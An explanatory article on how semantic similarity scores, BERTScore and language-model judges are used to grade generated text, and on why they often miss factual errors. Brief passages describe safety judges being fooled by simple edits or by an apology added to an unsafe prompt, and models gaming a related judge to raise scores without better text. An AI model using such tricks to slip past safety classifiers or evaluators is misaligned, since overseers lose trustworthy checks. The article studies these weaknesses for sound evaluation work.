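# Semantic similarity and language-model judges as measures of text quality: what the scores miss and how to check them

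## What do these scores stand in for, and when is such a score valid?

Automatic evaluation of generated text means grading a computer program's writing without a person reading it. The programs are mostly language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. They write far more summaries, translations and answers than people could check. Two kinds of automatic score are widely used. Similarity scores measure how close a text is in meaning to another text that people already trust. Judge scores come from a second language model, which receives the text and instructions for grading it.

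Suppose a hospital's system has summarized the notes of each of 1,000 patients, and someone has to decide whether the summaries are good. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians took about ten minutes to grade each summary of this kind. At that rate, grading all 1,000 would take about 167 hours, or a month of one clinician's working time. The hospital will want a score that replaces most of that reading.

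### Quality and its proxies

Quality is whatever the evaluator wants to know about a text, and it has to be defined as named criteria before a score can measure it. In the hospital study, clinicians graded summaries on nine criteria: whether a summary cited the notes, was accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible and succinct, combined the facts into one picture, and avoided stigmatizing language. A summary can do well on most of these and still name the wrong drug, so giving it a single quality score requires deciding how much each criterion counts.

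A proxy is a score that an evaluator uses in place of quality because quality itself is hard to measure. Many proxies compare the output with another text. A reference is a text, usually written by a person, that the evaluator treats as a good answer. A source is the document the output should be faithful to, which for the hospital is the patient's notes. The difference matters because a physician's summary used as the reference may leave out an allergy that the notes record.

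An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word or a text. The model learns to give similar lists to words and texts with similar uses. The usual measure of how similar two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

A judge is a language model that scores, compares or checks another model's output. In pairwise judging, it receives two summaries of the same patient and picks the better one. In direct judging, it gives one summary a number, such as 4 out of 5 for accuracy. In rubric judging, it answers yes or no to a list of criteria, such as whether the summary names every current medication. Pairwise judging suits a choice between two systems, but the better of two summaries may still be unfit for use. Croxford and colleagues used direct judging and gave the judge the same notes, summary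 and grading instructions that the clinicians had. On a test set of 40 summaries, the scores from their best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, came close to the median scores of seven human graders. It took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents per summary, so judging the hospital's 1,000 summaries would take about six hours and cost $50.

### How the scores came into use

The older automatic scores count words. BLEU, which dates from 2002 and became the standard in machine translation, counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a reference and penalizes very short outputs. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced similar counts for summaries, with human-written summaries as the references. These counts are fast and cost almost nothing, but good paraphrases score low. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU ranks the incorrect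 "people like visiting places abroad" above the correct "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares "people like" with the reference and the second shares only "cars". BLEU also barely drops when an output swaps cause and effect in a long sentence, because nearly all the short word sequences survive. Zhang and colleagues proposed comparing embeddings instead of words.

Human grading has neither problem but is slow, which explains much of the appeal of judges. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 research papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Judges appeared in less than 1 percent of papers before 2023 and in 46 percent in 2025. By then, human evaluation had fallen from 51 to 43 percent. Papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to report human grading too, so the decline doesn't show that judges have simply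 replaced people. But only 16 percent of the 2025 papers compared the judge's verdicts with human ones. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of research on long-form text, found judges in half of its hand-annotated papers, and a fifth of those papers had judges grade aspects that no person graded.

Word-counting metrics also remained in use, with 87 percent of the translation papers still reporting BLEU. When Yang and colleagues checked 50 papers by hand, at most 36 percent of the mentions of an automatic metric stated which criterion the metric was meant to measure.

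### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory grew out of efforts by psychologists, educators and political scientists to measure things that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence or democracy. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges. They follow a scheme with four levels, which are the concept with all its possible meanings ("a good summary"), the definition the evaluator settles on (the nine criteria), the scoring procedure (a judge with its instructions) and the scores. Validity is how well the scores reflect the quality that the definition describes. Reliability is how consistent the scores are when nothing relevant has changed. Random error makes scores unreliable, while systematic error, which pushes every score the same way, makes them invalid but can leave them consistent.

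It is easy to read too much into reliability figures. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) says a reliability of 0.7 means that 70 percent of the variation in a judge's scores reflects true differences in quality and 30 percent is measurement error. But the paper computes the figure without any human grades, so it can show only that 70 percent of the variation is stable. A judge that consistently gives higher scores to long sentences would also produce stable differences.

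The most common way to check a judge's reliability is to ask it the same question again. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, did this with 16 judges, using a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. The most repeatable was Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, which scored 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Yet when they showed it each pair of answers in both orders, its share of verdicts for the answer in the first position was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Repeating the question could not have revealed this bias towards one position, because the bias was present in every repeat.

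A better check is to edit the text and see how the score responds. The score should stay the same when an edit leaves quality unchanged (invariance) and move when an edit changes quality (sensitivity). *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin. Putting the claim in a different register should not affect a verdict on its accuracy, but changing "this basin" to "all basins" should if the evidence covers only one. Whether an edit changes quality depends on the criterion rather than the size of the edit, so a change of register matters when judging tone but not when judging accuracy. Edits that preserve quality are also harder to write than they look. Chen and colleagues had a model pad sentences with filler such as "as is well known", and human readers found that about two thirds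 of the first 46 padded sentences now claimed something different.

A judge that answers "good" to every text is perfectly reliable, because it gives the same verdict on every repeat, and perfectly invariant, because reformatting or reordering never changes that verdict. If 950 of the hospital's 1,000 summaries are sound, it is also right 95 percent of the time. But it has no validity, because its verdicts carry no information about which 50 summaries are faulty. Chen and colleagues compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck on one reading. They score it (1, 0), with invariance first and sensitivity second, and they score a judge that reverses its verdict after any edit (0, 1). Both pairs average 0.5, which is why they always report both numbers. The seven real judges they tested were much more invariant than sensitive, averaging 0.945 for invariance and 0.319 for sensitivity.

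Validity for one use also does not establish validity for another. In *LLJ Cards*, a set of 45 questions for people who set up judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) stress that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores in a particular context, not to the judge itself. They also want evaluators to define the criteria before choosing the tool. Norman and colleagues' results support the first point. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on a benchmark of human preferences between answers but near the bottom on a benchmark of objectively correct answers, so validating it on preferences alone would not have revealed this weakness.

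Papers don't all use these words in the same way. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) lists agreement with correct labels, which is evidence of validity, as one component of a judge's "reliability". A judge described as reliable may therefore be consistent or accurate, and only the paper's methods section will show which is meant.

### False passes and false alarms

A judge that labels each output "acceptable" or "faulty" can make two kinds of mistakes. A false pass is a faulty output that the judge approves, and a false alarm is a good output that it flags. Suppose again that 50 of the 1,000 summaries contain an error, and that a judge flags 60, of which 30 are faulty. It has approved 20 of the 50 faulty summaries, a false-pass rate of 40 percent, and flagged 30 of the 950 good ones, a false-alarm rate of about 3 percent.

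Many studies report a "false positive rate" instead, and the term can mean either of these. If a study counts detecting an error as positive, its false positives are false alarms, and this judge's rate is 3 percent. If it counts approval as positive, they are false passes, and the rate is 40 percent. Readers need to know what a study counted as positive before comparing its rate with any other.

A capable judge can raise many false alarms because it was asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a system in which several language models worked together and a judge looked for hallucinations, meaning falsehoods that a model states as fact. The judge was asked whether a text contained any statement incompatible with the facts. A sentence such as "the earlier draft wrongly gave the dose as 50 mg" counts as a hallucination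 under that question because it contains a false dose, even though it asserts nothing false. Three capable judges made the same mistake when the researchers scored them in the same way, so the question needed to change, and a better model would not have helped. The false alarms were also more common on one side of the study's comparison, so they biased the result, whereas random errors would only have added noise.

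### Four assumptions behind the use of judges

In the position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted language-model judges before anyone had properly examined them. From a review of commonly cited papers, which they do not present as exhaustive, they identify four assumptions: that judges can stand in for human judgment, are capable evaluators, make evaluation scalable, and are cost-effective. The paper relies more on argument and other people's experiments than on new measurements.

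People usually defend using judges in place of human raters by pointing out that the two sets of scores rise and fall together. Measurement theorists call this convergent validity, and it is weak evidence when the human scores are poor, as they often are. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation that found missing definitions and vague instructions throughout. They also compare how studies measured fluency in SummEval, a widely used collection of summaries with human grades. The original graders compared five summaries at a time and rated the quality of individual sentences from 1 to 5. One later study of judges wrote its own definition and used a scale of 1 to 3, another kept the original definition but added a scale of 1 to 100, and a third gave no definition. A correlation between such scores and the human ones is hard to interpret. These problems weaken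 the evidence for judges but don't directly show that judges are inaccurate, and careful studies can avoid them. In the hospital study, for example, the judge and the clinicians used the same instrument, which its developers had already tested on physicians.

The paper describes several kinds of failure in judges' capability. Judges apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in the instructions, and they confuse criteria, so a fluency score partly reflects relevance. Their explanations sound plausible, but the studies that praised those explanations did not test whether they reflected how the judge had reached its score. Small changes to a text can reverse a verdict, and in one experiment simple changes led a judge screening for harmful content to pass up to 100 percent of the harmful texts. The paper also questions whether a model can grade tasks it is weak at. That concern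 has weakened somewhat since 2025. On the benchmark of objectively correct answers, Norman and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, chose the right answer 67 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4 managed 81 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 managed 96, both from early 2026. But greater skill alone does not ensure that a judge follows the evaluator's definition of a criterion.

Judges can process a great many texts, but the challenge to their scalability is that scores may lose their meaning when judges also generate training data and reward models during training. The public benchmarks that researchers use to validate judges may already be in the judges' training data. A model that learns from one judge's preferences and is then graded by a closely related judge has in effect learned the grading criteria in advance. Developers who compete on scores may also improve the scores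 without improving the texts. As an example of a surface cue influencing a judge, the paper cites a finding that adding an apology to an unsafe prompt can lead a safety judge to classify it as harmless. The argument applies most strongly to judges used in training, and much less to a hospital that grades finished summaries with an unrelated model.

Chehbouni and colleagues concede that judges are generally cheaper than people, but they argue that the comparison is incomplete. They recall that researchers also welcomed Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, as cheap and scalable before data quality declined and critics objected to the low pay. With judges, they argue, the comparison omits the lost income of those same workers, the energy that large models consume, and social biases that may pass unnoticed into decisions based on the scores. Measurement theorists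 study such effects under consequential validity, which concerns the consequences of using a score. These effects don't establish whether the score is accurate. For the hospital, the most important omission from the figure of five cents per summary is probably the harm to a patient when a summary with a wrong dose is mistakenly passed. *LLJ Cards* includes a question where users write down what harm an incorrect evaluation could do.

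## How is a semantic similarity score computed, and what does its number mean?

The simplest semantic similarity score compares one embedding of the output with one embedding of the reference. BERTScore, the other common kind, embeds every word in both texts separately and pairs each word with the closest word in the other text.

### One embedding per text

An embedding model splits a text into word pieces, which are whole words or fragments of rarer words, and computes a list of numbers for each piece. It then combines these lists into one, often by averaging them, so a short sentence and a long paragraph may both end up as 768 numbers. The cosine similarity of two embeddings x and y is

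cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

The dot product x · y multiplies the first number in x by the first in y, the second by the second and so on, then adds the results. The length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in x. Suppose two embeddings had only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and each has length 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) doubles both the dot product and that embedding's length, so the cosine, which depends only on the embeddings' directions, is still 0.96.

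Whether similar directions mean similar texts depends on training. Developers collect pairs of texts that belong together and adjust the model until each text is closer to its true partner than to other texts, a method called contrastive training. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, gives the usual objective. For each text, training reduces the quantity

loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

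where s₊ is the similarity to the true partner, the sⱼ are the similarities to all the candidates (the true partner among them), and τ is a small constant called the temperature. The fraction is the true partner's share of the total, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches 1.

Much therefore depends on which texts are paired in training. *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (2022) introduced E5, a model that learned from a very large set of text pairs collected from the web. *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024), which describes E5's multilingual successor, lists pairs such as news headlines and their articles, Reddit comments and their replies, questions and answers, and scientific papers and papers they cite. Some newer models learn from artificial pairs. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) describes training on about 150 million pairs written by a language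 model.

A Reddit reply and the comment above it count as partners, even though the reply may contradict the comment. This kind of training rewards a shared topic and context, whether or not the two texts make the same claim. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from psycholinguistics between related words, such as "dog" and "bone", and similar words, such as "dog" and "wolf". Neither relation makes two words interchangeable. Warfarin and heparin both prevent blood clots and appear in similar sentences, but a summary that confuses them is wrong.

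The survey notes that a model learns little from wrong partners on a completely different subject. To teach finer distinctions, many developers therefore add "hard negatives", which are wrong partners that closely resemble the right one. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes a typical recent training sequence: broad contrastive training, then search tasks with hard negatives, then a mixture of tasks that includes semantic similarity. But a hard negative for a search task is a passage that doesn't answer the query, and it may contain no factual errors.

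### BERTScore, word piece by word piece

BERTScore skips the step of merging everything into one embedding. It takes its embeddings from BERT or a related model such as RoBERTa, which learned language mainly by predicting hidden words from the words around them. The embedding of a word piece depends on its sentence, so "bank" has different embeddings beside "river" and beside "loan". If the output has m pieces o₁ to oₘ and the reference has n pieces r₁ to rₙ, then

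precision P = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(oᵢ, rⱼ)

recall R = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(oᵢ, rⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

To compute precision, the program matches each piece of the output to the most similar piece of the reference and averages the similarity scores. Precision falls when the output contains material that the reference lacks. For recall, the program matches each piece of the reference to the most similar piece of the output, so recall falls when the output leaves something out. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

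In an invented example, the reference reads "patient takes warfarin", the output reads "patient takes heparin", and each word counts as one piece. The best matches score 0.98 for "patient", 0.97 for "takes" and 0.90 for "heparin", whose closest match is "warfarin". Precision is (0.98 + 0.97 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.95, although the output names the wrong drug. If the same pairs are also the best matches in the other direction, recall and F1 are 0.95 as well. The error affects the score even less in a longer text. With 99 other pieces matching at 0.98, the wrong drug lowers precision only from 0.98 to 0.979.

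Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that counts rare words more heavily. If the drug name counted four times as much as each of the other two words, precision in the invented case would still be 0.925. The weighting helped slightly in some of their tests but not in others, and they left it out of most experiments.

Across 16 German-to-English translation systems in those tests, a system's average BERTScore F1 had a correlation of 0.999 with its human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.971 for BLEU. Individual translations were much harder to score. BERTScore ranked two translations in the same order as people did in roughly 78 percent of cases, and BLEU did so in about 71 percent. Averaging over thousands of sentences cancels many of the errors on single sentences, so BERTScore is better suited to choosing between two summarization systems than to approving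 one patient's summary.

Length is another practical limit. With BERT and RoBERTa, the program cuts off any text after 510 word pieces, according to its download page, PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*. A comparison between a summary and a patient's full notes would leave out most of the notes, and the score would not show the omission.

### Why 0.8 has no fixed meaning

A cosine can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but most models use only a small part of that range. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines* reports that BERTScore often lies between 0.85 and 0.95 with the large RoBERTa model, the default for English. A score of 0.85 is therefore at the bottom of the usual range, even though it may look good.

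Many models place their embeddings in a narrow region, so even the embeddings of unrelated texts point in similar directions. The temperature used in contrastive training can contribute to this. E5 used a temperature of 0.01. Suppose a text's true partner scores 0.80 and the only other candidate scores 0.75. Dividing the gap of 0.05 by 0.01 gives 5, and exp(5) is about 148, so the true partner gets 148 times the weight of the other candidate, or more than 99 percent of the softmax probability. Lowering the wrong candidate's score to 0.2 would reduce the training loss by almost nothing.

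BERTScore has an optional correction called baseline rescaling. It replaces each score X with (X − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of sentences paired at random from a large collection. Unrelated pairs then score about 0, and a perfect match still scores 1. In the example on the download page, an F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. With that baseline, the invented score of 0.95 for the wrong drug becomes 0.71. Rescaling makes scores easier to read but leaves their order unchanged, so any faulty text that outranked a sound one still does. Because rescaling changes the numbers this much, it helps to report the exact settings with every score, as the download page advises.

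The same difficulty affects whole-text embeddings, where it matters more because people often set a threshold. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six widely used embedding models on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 under one model had an average human rating of 0.763 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those near 0.8 under another averaged 0.189. People rated 24.5 percent of all pairs at 0.8 or higher.

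| Model | Rank correlation with human ratings | Pairs with a cosine of 0.8 or more | Share of those that people also rated 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

Rank correlation is 1 when two sets of scores put the pairs in the same order. Of the six, e5-base has the highest rank correlation, but a threshold of 0.8 is nearly useless with it. If a hospital approved every summary that scored above 0.8, changing its embedding model could lead it to approve far more summaries even though none of them had improved.

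Larger and newer models differ in the same way. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) compares 18,785 pairs of idiom definitions using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The average similarity was 0.67 with the OpenAI model and 0.78 with Qwen, and a threshold of 0.716 kept 6,027 pairs with the OpenAI model and 14,108 with Qwen. The two models largely agreed on how the pairs ranked, but subtracting 0.11 from every Qwen score would not make the scores match, because the difference varied widely from pair to pair.

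The order in which cosine ranks pairs of texts is more reliable than the scores themselves, though it also depends on the model. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared cosine with 18 other simple formulas on 19 models. The best alternative improved rank correlation with the correct labels by an average of only 0.001 on the ten models with well-spread embeddings, and by 0.055 on the nine with crowded embeddings. Most models trained specifically to compare texts were in the well-spread group, so replacing cosine with another simple formula would rarely help an evaluator.

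Tacheny's remedy is to calibrate each model's cosine to the human scale by fitting a rising curve to separate pairs that people have rated. For every model, 79 to 86 percent of the pairs that scored above 0.8 after calibration were similar. But the curves did not work reliably on two other collections, where people had rated how related the sentences were. On both, calibration moved three of the six models further from the human ratings. An evaluator would need human ratings of the same kind of text, based on the same definition of similarity. Even a well-calibrated score estimates only how similar people would find two texts, not whether the output is correct.

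### Can a cosine be arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raise a more radical objection. They studied a simple type of recommender system that learns an embedding for each user and item, then predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings. The embeddings are trained only to give good predictions, and many different sets of embeddings give exactly the same predictions.

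Suppose two films have the embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1), and a user has (2, 1). The predicted interest is 7 for the first film and 5 for the second, and the cosine between the films is 0.8. If we divide the first number of each film by 3 and multiply the user's first number by 3, the films become (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the user becomes (6, 1). The predictions are still 7 and 5, but the cosine between the films is now 0. If nothing in training favours one version over the other, the cosine is arbitrary. These numbers are invented, but the argument comes from Steck and colleagues, who also show that, in one extreme case, a permitted rescaling makes every item completely dissimilar to every other.

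Whether this applies depends on the penalty that training uses to keep the numbers small. The proof covers linear models whose penalty applies only to the product of the user and item embeddings. When the penalty applies to each set separately, the embeddings can no longer be rescaled freely and the cosines are unique, though the paper leaves open whether they are the best measure of similarity. The experiment used simulated users and items. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, which include all the text models discussed here, but do not prove it. They suggest training on cosine directly as one solution.

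*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that this solution is already common practice. Contrastive training usually scales every embedding to length 1 before computing the loss, so a rescaling like the one above would change the loss. Bouhsine accepts that the warning holds for models trained on dot products and for embeddings scaled to length 1 only after training.

The proof therefore doesn't apply to most whole-text embedding models. The case for BERTScore is weaker, because BERT and RoBERTa were trained to predict words and the scaling comes afterwards. BERTScore agrees closely with human ratings of translation systems, which is good evidence that its cosines are far from arbitrary in practice, but this would have to be tested again for a new kind of text. Bouhsine's argument also doesn't solve the problem of scale. E5 was trained on cosine, but a score of 0.8 from E5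 still means something very different from a score of 0.8 from another model.

### What the reference contributes

Every score of this kind also depends on the reference. If a physician's reference omits an allergy and the output correctly includes it, the words about the allergy have no close match in the reference, so precision falls. A good answer that takes a different approach from the reference scores lower on both precision and recall.

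This problem can be serious for image captions, because one picture allows many true descriptions. Zhang and colleagues compared BERTScore with human ratings of 12 captioning systems, using about five reference captions per image and counting only the best match. Recall had a correlation of 0.888 with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human's. The correlation was 0.322 for F1 and −0.105 for precision, which is too weak to be useful. One likely reason is that precision penalizes true details that no reference mentions. More references help, but people have to write them. F1, which the paper recommends in general, would have been a poor choice here.

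Generic text can score high because it is slightly similar to almost any reference. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, using the task of reconstructing the speech a person is hearing from recordings of brain activity. They scored fixed outputs that ignored the recordings. "The the" earned a BERTScore F1 of 0.868 and "I don't know" earned 0.800, although the word error rate was above 95 percent. Earlier work had reported a score of about 0.84 for an actual decoder, which is lower than the score for "the the".

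The formulas explain much of this. Several pieces of the output can match the same piece of the reference, so precision stays high even when two copies of "the" match a single "the". Recall matches each reference word to the most similar word in the output, and in a crowded embedding space even a poor match scores well above zero. The fixed outputs' scores of 0.80 to 0.87 are also close to the baseline of about 0.83 for random English sentences under the default settings. If the study used those settings, unrelated text should score roughly the same. The comparison with the earlier decoder also assumes that both scores came from the same model and scaling.

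The hospital could easily test any similarity score by scoring the same stock summary against all 1,000 patients' references, or each real summary against a different patient's reference, and seeing how far the average drops. If it hardly drops, most of the score comes from both texts being hospital summaries.

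## Why do similarity scores miss factual errors?

Similarity scores depend mostly on topic and wording, so a false sentence can score high when it shares its topic and nearly all of its words with the true one. Zhang and colleagues, who created BERTScore, found this problem in it. They ranked 560 machine translations by similarity to their reference translations, once using human ratings and once using BERTScore, with rank 1 as the closest. One translation said Hungary closed its border on Tuesday night instead of Monday night. People ranked it 413th, and BERTScore ranked it 135th. Another gave poor English, instead of poor German, as an obstacle to finding work. People ranked it 558th, almost last, and BERTScore ranked it 131st.

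BERTScore also underrated a correct translation. The reference gave a man's height as 5ft 11in, and the translation gave it as 1.80 metres, which is the same to within a centimetre. People ranked this translation 124th, while BERTScore ranked it 551st. Any score threshold low enough to accept it would also accept the translations with the wrong day and the wrong language.

### Five kinds of error

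The errors in this table, which uses invented examples, change a fact but leave most of the wording alone.

| Kind of error | Patient's notes | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | No history of seizures | History of seizures |
| Swapped name | Referred to Dr Patel | Referred to Dr Novak |
| Number or date | 5 mg daily | 50 mg daily |
| Reversed roles | Daughter cares for patient | Patient cares for daughter |
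| Overstated claim | Possible pneumonia | Pneumonia |

Much of the early testing concerned negation. In one example from *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh, 2023), BLEURT-20, a metric trained on human ratings of translations, scored a sentence 0.67 even though it negated its reference. The paper also measures how sensitive several metrics are to errors that researchers deliberately inserted into translations. Cosine similarity computed with the embedding model all-mpnet had a sensitivity of 0.98 when an unrelated text replaced the translation, but 0.14 for a negation, 0.12 for a changed name, 0.07 for a word replaced by its opposite and 0.01 for a changed number.

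Retraining helped with the errors it covered. After Anschütz and colleagues trained all-mpnet further on negated and paraphrased sentences, its sensitivity rose to 0.65 for negation and 0.24 for opposites. But it reached only 0.02 for changed numbers and fell to 0.04 for changed names.

Negation is no longer the hardest case for embedding models. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that turns a sentence into a diagram of who did what to whom, changes one element and writes the sentence out again. "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake". Another edit replaces a word with a broader one, so that "Penguins can't fly" becomes the overstated "Birds can't fly". *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test 14 embedding models in more than 275 languages. Each model had to place a translation closer to the original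 English sentence than to the altered one. No model got every case right. Negation was the easiest edit on all three datasets, while reversed roles, opposites and broader words were harder, and about equally so. Many of the languages have little training text, which lowers the overall scores, so the comparison between kinds of error is more useful than the scores themselves.

*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that larger embedding models handle negation better than smaller ones, with some exceptions.

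Similarity scores miss more errors in longer texts. In the tests by Michail and colleagues, accuracy was 15 to 16 percent lower on paragraphs, where each edit changed only one sentence, than on single sentences. Length can also matter within a sentence. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), "not" was added to a 44-word sentence saying that funding may be available, and the two versions still had a cosine similarity of 0.98.

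Embedding models handle numbers especially badly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer said an investor owns a 20 percent stake and the other said 5 percent. On average, thirteen embedding models placed the right answer closer to the question 54 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Qwen3-Embedding-8B was right about 70 percent of the time when the numbers were percentages but only 52 percent with four-digit numbers. This test is harder than comparing a summary with a reference, because the model has to capture that 20 is more than 15. But the sensitivity of 0.01 that Anschütz and colleagues measured came from a direct comparison with a reference, so having to judge which number is larger doesn't fully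 explain the weakness.

### Why wording outweighs meaning

Similarity scores miss factual errors partly because the models behind them are trained to treat text from similar contexts as similar. Opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" appear in much the same contexts. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the models' insensitivity to negation to this training and tries to correct it with training examples written by a language model.

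A text with wrong facts can also score high because it is on the right topic. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compared biographies written by language models with correct ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.88 when the model knew who the person was and 0.80 when it did not but wrote a biography anyway. The two sets of scores overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. A made-up biography of a computer scientist can still describe the right field, which is enough to make it similar to the real one.

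Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a check in a working AI system that was supposed to reject rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. The check accepted any rewrite with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60. Frias tried 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it accepted all of them, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. A stricter threshold would have helped little, because these rewrites scored between 0.83 and 0.9997, while 15 faithful ones scored between 0.87 and 0.99.

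The AUC (area under the ROC curve) measures how well a score separates good texts from faulty ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good text scores better than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the faulty texts tend to score better. On Frias's two sets of instructions, the AUC was 0.43 and 0.44 for negations. It was 0.00 and 0.13 for rewrites that weakened "must" to "should", so these usually scored better than the faithful rewrites.

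Reversing an instruction may take one word, while restating it faithfully can change nearly all of them. In Frias's examples, a typical reversal shared about 72 percent of its words with the original, and a complete restatement shared about 6 percent. When he compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same word overlap, the two best model configurations distinguished them with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90. Some embeddings therefore do reflect the reversal, but differences in wording usually affect the cosine more. The exact values are uncertain because the tests used ten pairs per condition, short instructions in one style, and labels from one person.

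So a summary copied almost word for word from the hospital's notes, but with one wrong dose, could easily outscore an accurate summary that is worded differently.

### What it costs to catch 95 percent of errors

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) asked how many good texts a similarity check would flag if it had to catch nearly all hallucinated texts, which are those not supported by their source documents. His score averages three measures of how far a text departs from its source. The first is based on the cosine between the text and the closest source document, and the second is based on the share of content words with no similar word in the source. The third uses an entailment model to estimate whether the source supports each sentence.

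To set the threshold, Sinha took texts labelled as hallucinated and chose the score that 95 percent of them exceeded. This method, a form of conformal prediction, ensures that the check will catch about 95 percent of new hallucinations of the same kind. It does not guarantee any particular rate of false alarms, and that rate varied enormously between his four datasets.

| Dataset | Where the false texts came from | Hallucinations caught | False alarms |
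|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

Flagging 95 percent of texts at random would catch 95 percent of the hallucinations and wrongly flag 95 percent of the faithful texts. The tested check therefore did only slightly better than chance on RAGTruth, and on HaluEval it flagged every faithful answer.

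With swapped answers, faithful texts scored 0.11 on average and hallucinated ones 0.49, with no overlap, so a threshold of 0.47 separated them. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.30 and 0.33. Some hallucinations there were so similar to their sources that catching 95 percent of the hallucinations meant lowering the threshold to 0.06, which would also flag every faithful answer in the test.

On HaluEval, the false-alarm rate was 100 percent for the cosine measure alone, 100 percent for the entailment measure and 98 percent for the word measure, so averaging the three did not cause the problem. The rate was also 100 percent with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. When the check had to catch only 80 percent of hallucinations, the false-alarm rate was still 90 percent.

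Sinha also asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each HaluEval answer was faithful to its document. It wrongly flagged 7 percent of the faithful answers but caught only 67 percent of the hallucinations, so these rates are not directly comparable with those in the table. When Sinha relaxed the similarity threshold to catch 67 percent as well, similarity scoring still wrongly flagged about 78 percent of the faithful answers. The judge's result shows that many of these errors can be detected from the source.

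Some of the figures rest on few examples. About 92 percent of the 238 WikiBio texts were hallucinated, which leaves roughly 19 faithful ones for estimating false alarms. The RAGTruth figure comes from 65 faithful texts, with an error range of 77 to 94.5 percent. Sinha also argues that newer models make more plausible errors, which similarity cannot detect. That may be true, but his datasets differ in task and labelling as well as in the models that wrote the texts, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the model.

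### Why another study detected up to 97 percent

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, used cosine on the same HaluEval collection as Sinha and reports detection rates of 88 to 97 percent, depending on the embedding model. These rates seem to contradict Sinha's results, but they come from an easier task. Each test had a question, a right answer and a wrong answer, and the method succeeded if the right answer was closer to the question, so guessing would succeed half the time.

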